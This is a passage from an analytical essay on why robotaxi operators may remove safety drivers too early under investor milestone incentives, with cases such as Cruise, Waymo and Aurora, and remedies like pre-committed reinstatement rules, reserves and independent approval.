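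Koopman replies that many developers aren't planning for the long run. Venture capital usually comes with a timeline of about five years, which has proved too short to develop a self-driving car and deploy it at scale. Founders who expect to sell the company or take it public are rewarded for visible progress and can leave safety problems to the next owner. None of this describes Waymo, whose parent has supported it for well over a decade.

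Reputation also protects the public only if managers think about it before a crash. In the roundtable, Koopman argued that companies tend to underestimate how often things will go wrong and how much a few bad crashes would damage their reputation. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, added that the value of trust is hard to fit into a financial model, so managers are tempted to leave it out. Cruise did care about its reputation after its crash, when its staff prepared to tell federal regulators that opening an investigation was "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry." That concern led them to argue with the regulator when they should have been explaining what had happened.

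One company's crash can also harm its competitors by bringing new rules for everybody. A company deciding when to remove its drivers has no financial reason to consider that harm.

California's permits and safety-case requirement can catch some cases where a company removes drivers too early, but checks elsewhere are weaker. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, while European regulators approve them before sale, though *Regulating Robotaxis* cautions that people often overstate the difference. The courts may not make up for weaker checks. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) models a future in which all cars drive themselves and concludes that no conventional form of liability would do much to reduce accident risks.

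Operators have often waited to remove drivers, which is the best evidence against the moral hazard. Cruise let its 2019 target pass while SoftBank's money was on offer. Waymo launched its paid service with drivers in 2018, and it later spent nearly two years carrying only employees on driverless freeway trips. Motional missed its 2023 date, stopped selling rides in 2024 and still had operators aboard when it returned in March 2026. The model predicts such delays when going back to drivers is expensive and the backer is patient.

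Missing a deadline for removing safety drivers doesn't show restraint by the company, because a system that can't get across town without help keeps its driver whatever the managers' incentives are. The moral hazard matters during the short period when the cars are nearly good enough to drive alone, which is also when outsiders know least about them.

### Remedies

The simplest fix is to change what the backer pays for. If the backer releases its $200 million for a convincing safety case, whether or not the operator then removes its drivers, the threshold goes back to 90%. If it pays only if the cars keep running without drivers, the threshold recovers only to 60%. Putting the drivers back would then mean losing the $200 million as well as the $360 million, so a payment condition meant to prevent an early removal would make the operator even slower to correct one.

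An operator can also decide in advance what would make it put drivers back. It might commit to reinstating them on a type of road if the cars repeat a dangerous mistake there after a software fix, and name the person who has to give the order. To write such a rule, managers have to work out how many drivers they would need and where they would find them, which should correct any belief that going back is cheap. Writing the rule before anyone has a decision to defend also guards against escalation of commitment. Investors who have seen the rule may treat a return to safety drivers as part of the plan, which would make going back less damaging. Cruise had to give federal regulators something similar under its 2024 settlement, but it would have been most useful a year earlier.

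A backer could easily have held back enough money to pay drivers for all 950 of Cruise's cars for three months. That would have cost about $49 million, less than 4% of what SoftBank had promised. But wages were a small part of Cruise's losses, and keeping the whole company running through a six-month interruption would have taken a reserve of nearly $1 billion, most of the milestone payment. Few startups could leave that much money untouched, and a company with a rich parent would have to trust the parent not to take it back. Managers also shouldn't be allowed to keep whatever they don't spend, because that would give them another reason to leave the drivers out.

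Criteria and reserves that make reversal cheaper also make it rational for the operator to remove its drivers sooner. In the model, cutting the cost of reversal from $360 million to $60 million lowers the threshold for removing them from 90% to 60%, because the company's mistakes now cost it less. But this protects pedestrians from unready cars only if the company also brings its drivers back fast enough to prevent crashes.

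Someone outside the company, or at least outside the bonus plan, therefore needs to approve the removal. Widen suggested internal procedures to protect the decision, along with safety drivers in all test vehicles and insurance policies of $10 million to $15 million. The insurance would help victims, but it is far too small to offset a nine-figure milestone payment. Koopman wants developers to follow the industry's own safety standards and independent parties to confirm that they do. Koopman helped write one of those standards and so has a stake in the recommendation, but it would at least make companies' claims comparable.

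Aurora's dispute with PACCAR shows how independent approval might work and how it might fail. PACCAR built the trucks, would have shared the blame for a crash, and depended much less than Aurora on the launch date. Aurora accepted PACCAR's request for a person in the driver's seat, then switched to another manufacturer's trucks and ran them with the seat empty. The switch may have been entirely reasonable, since PACCAR's stated objection was to prototype parts, but an operator that can choose who approves its vehicles can also look for a more lenient approver.

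A government reviewer is harder to replace and has the opposite bias. The public will blame an official who approves a robotaxi that kills someone, but hardly anyone will blame an official who delays a safe one for a year, though people may die in crashes it would have avoided. So a reviewer could reasonably demand 99% certainty where 90% would be better for everyone. One way to limit this is to let the operator remove drivers from a small number of cars first, as California did when it confined Cruise to a few streets at night, and to approve more only as the evidence comes in. An operator with 20 driverless cars instead of 950 could staff every car again with 56 full-time drivers, and could keep that many on the payroll until it was sure it didn't need them.
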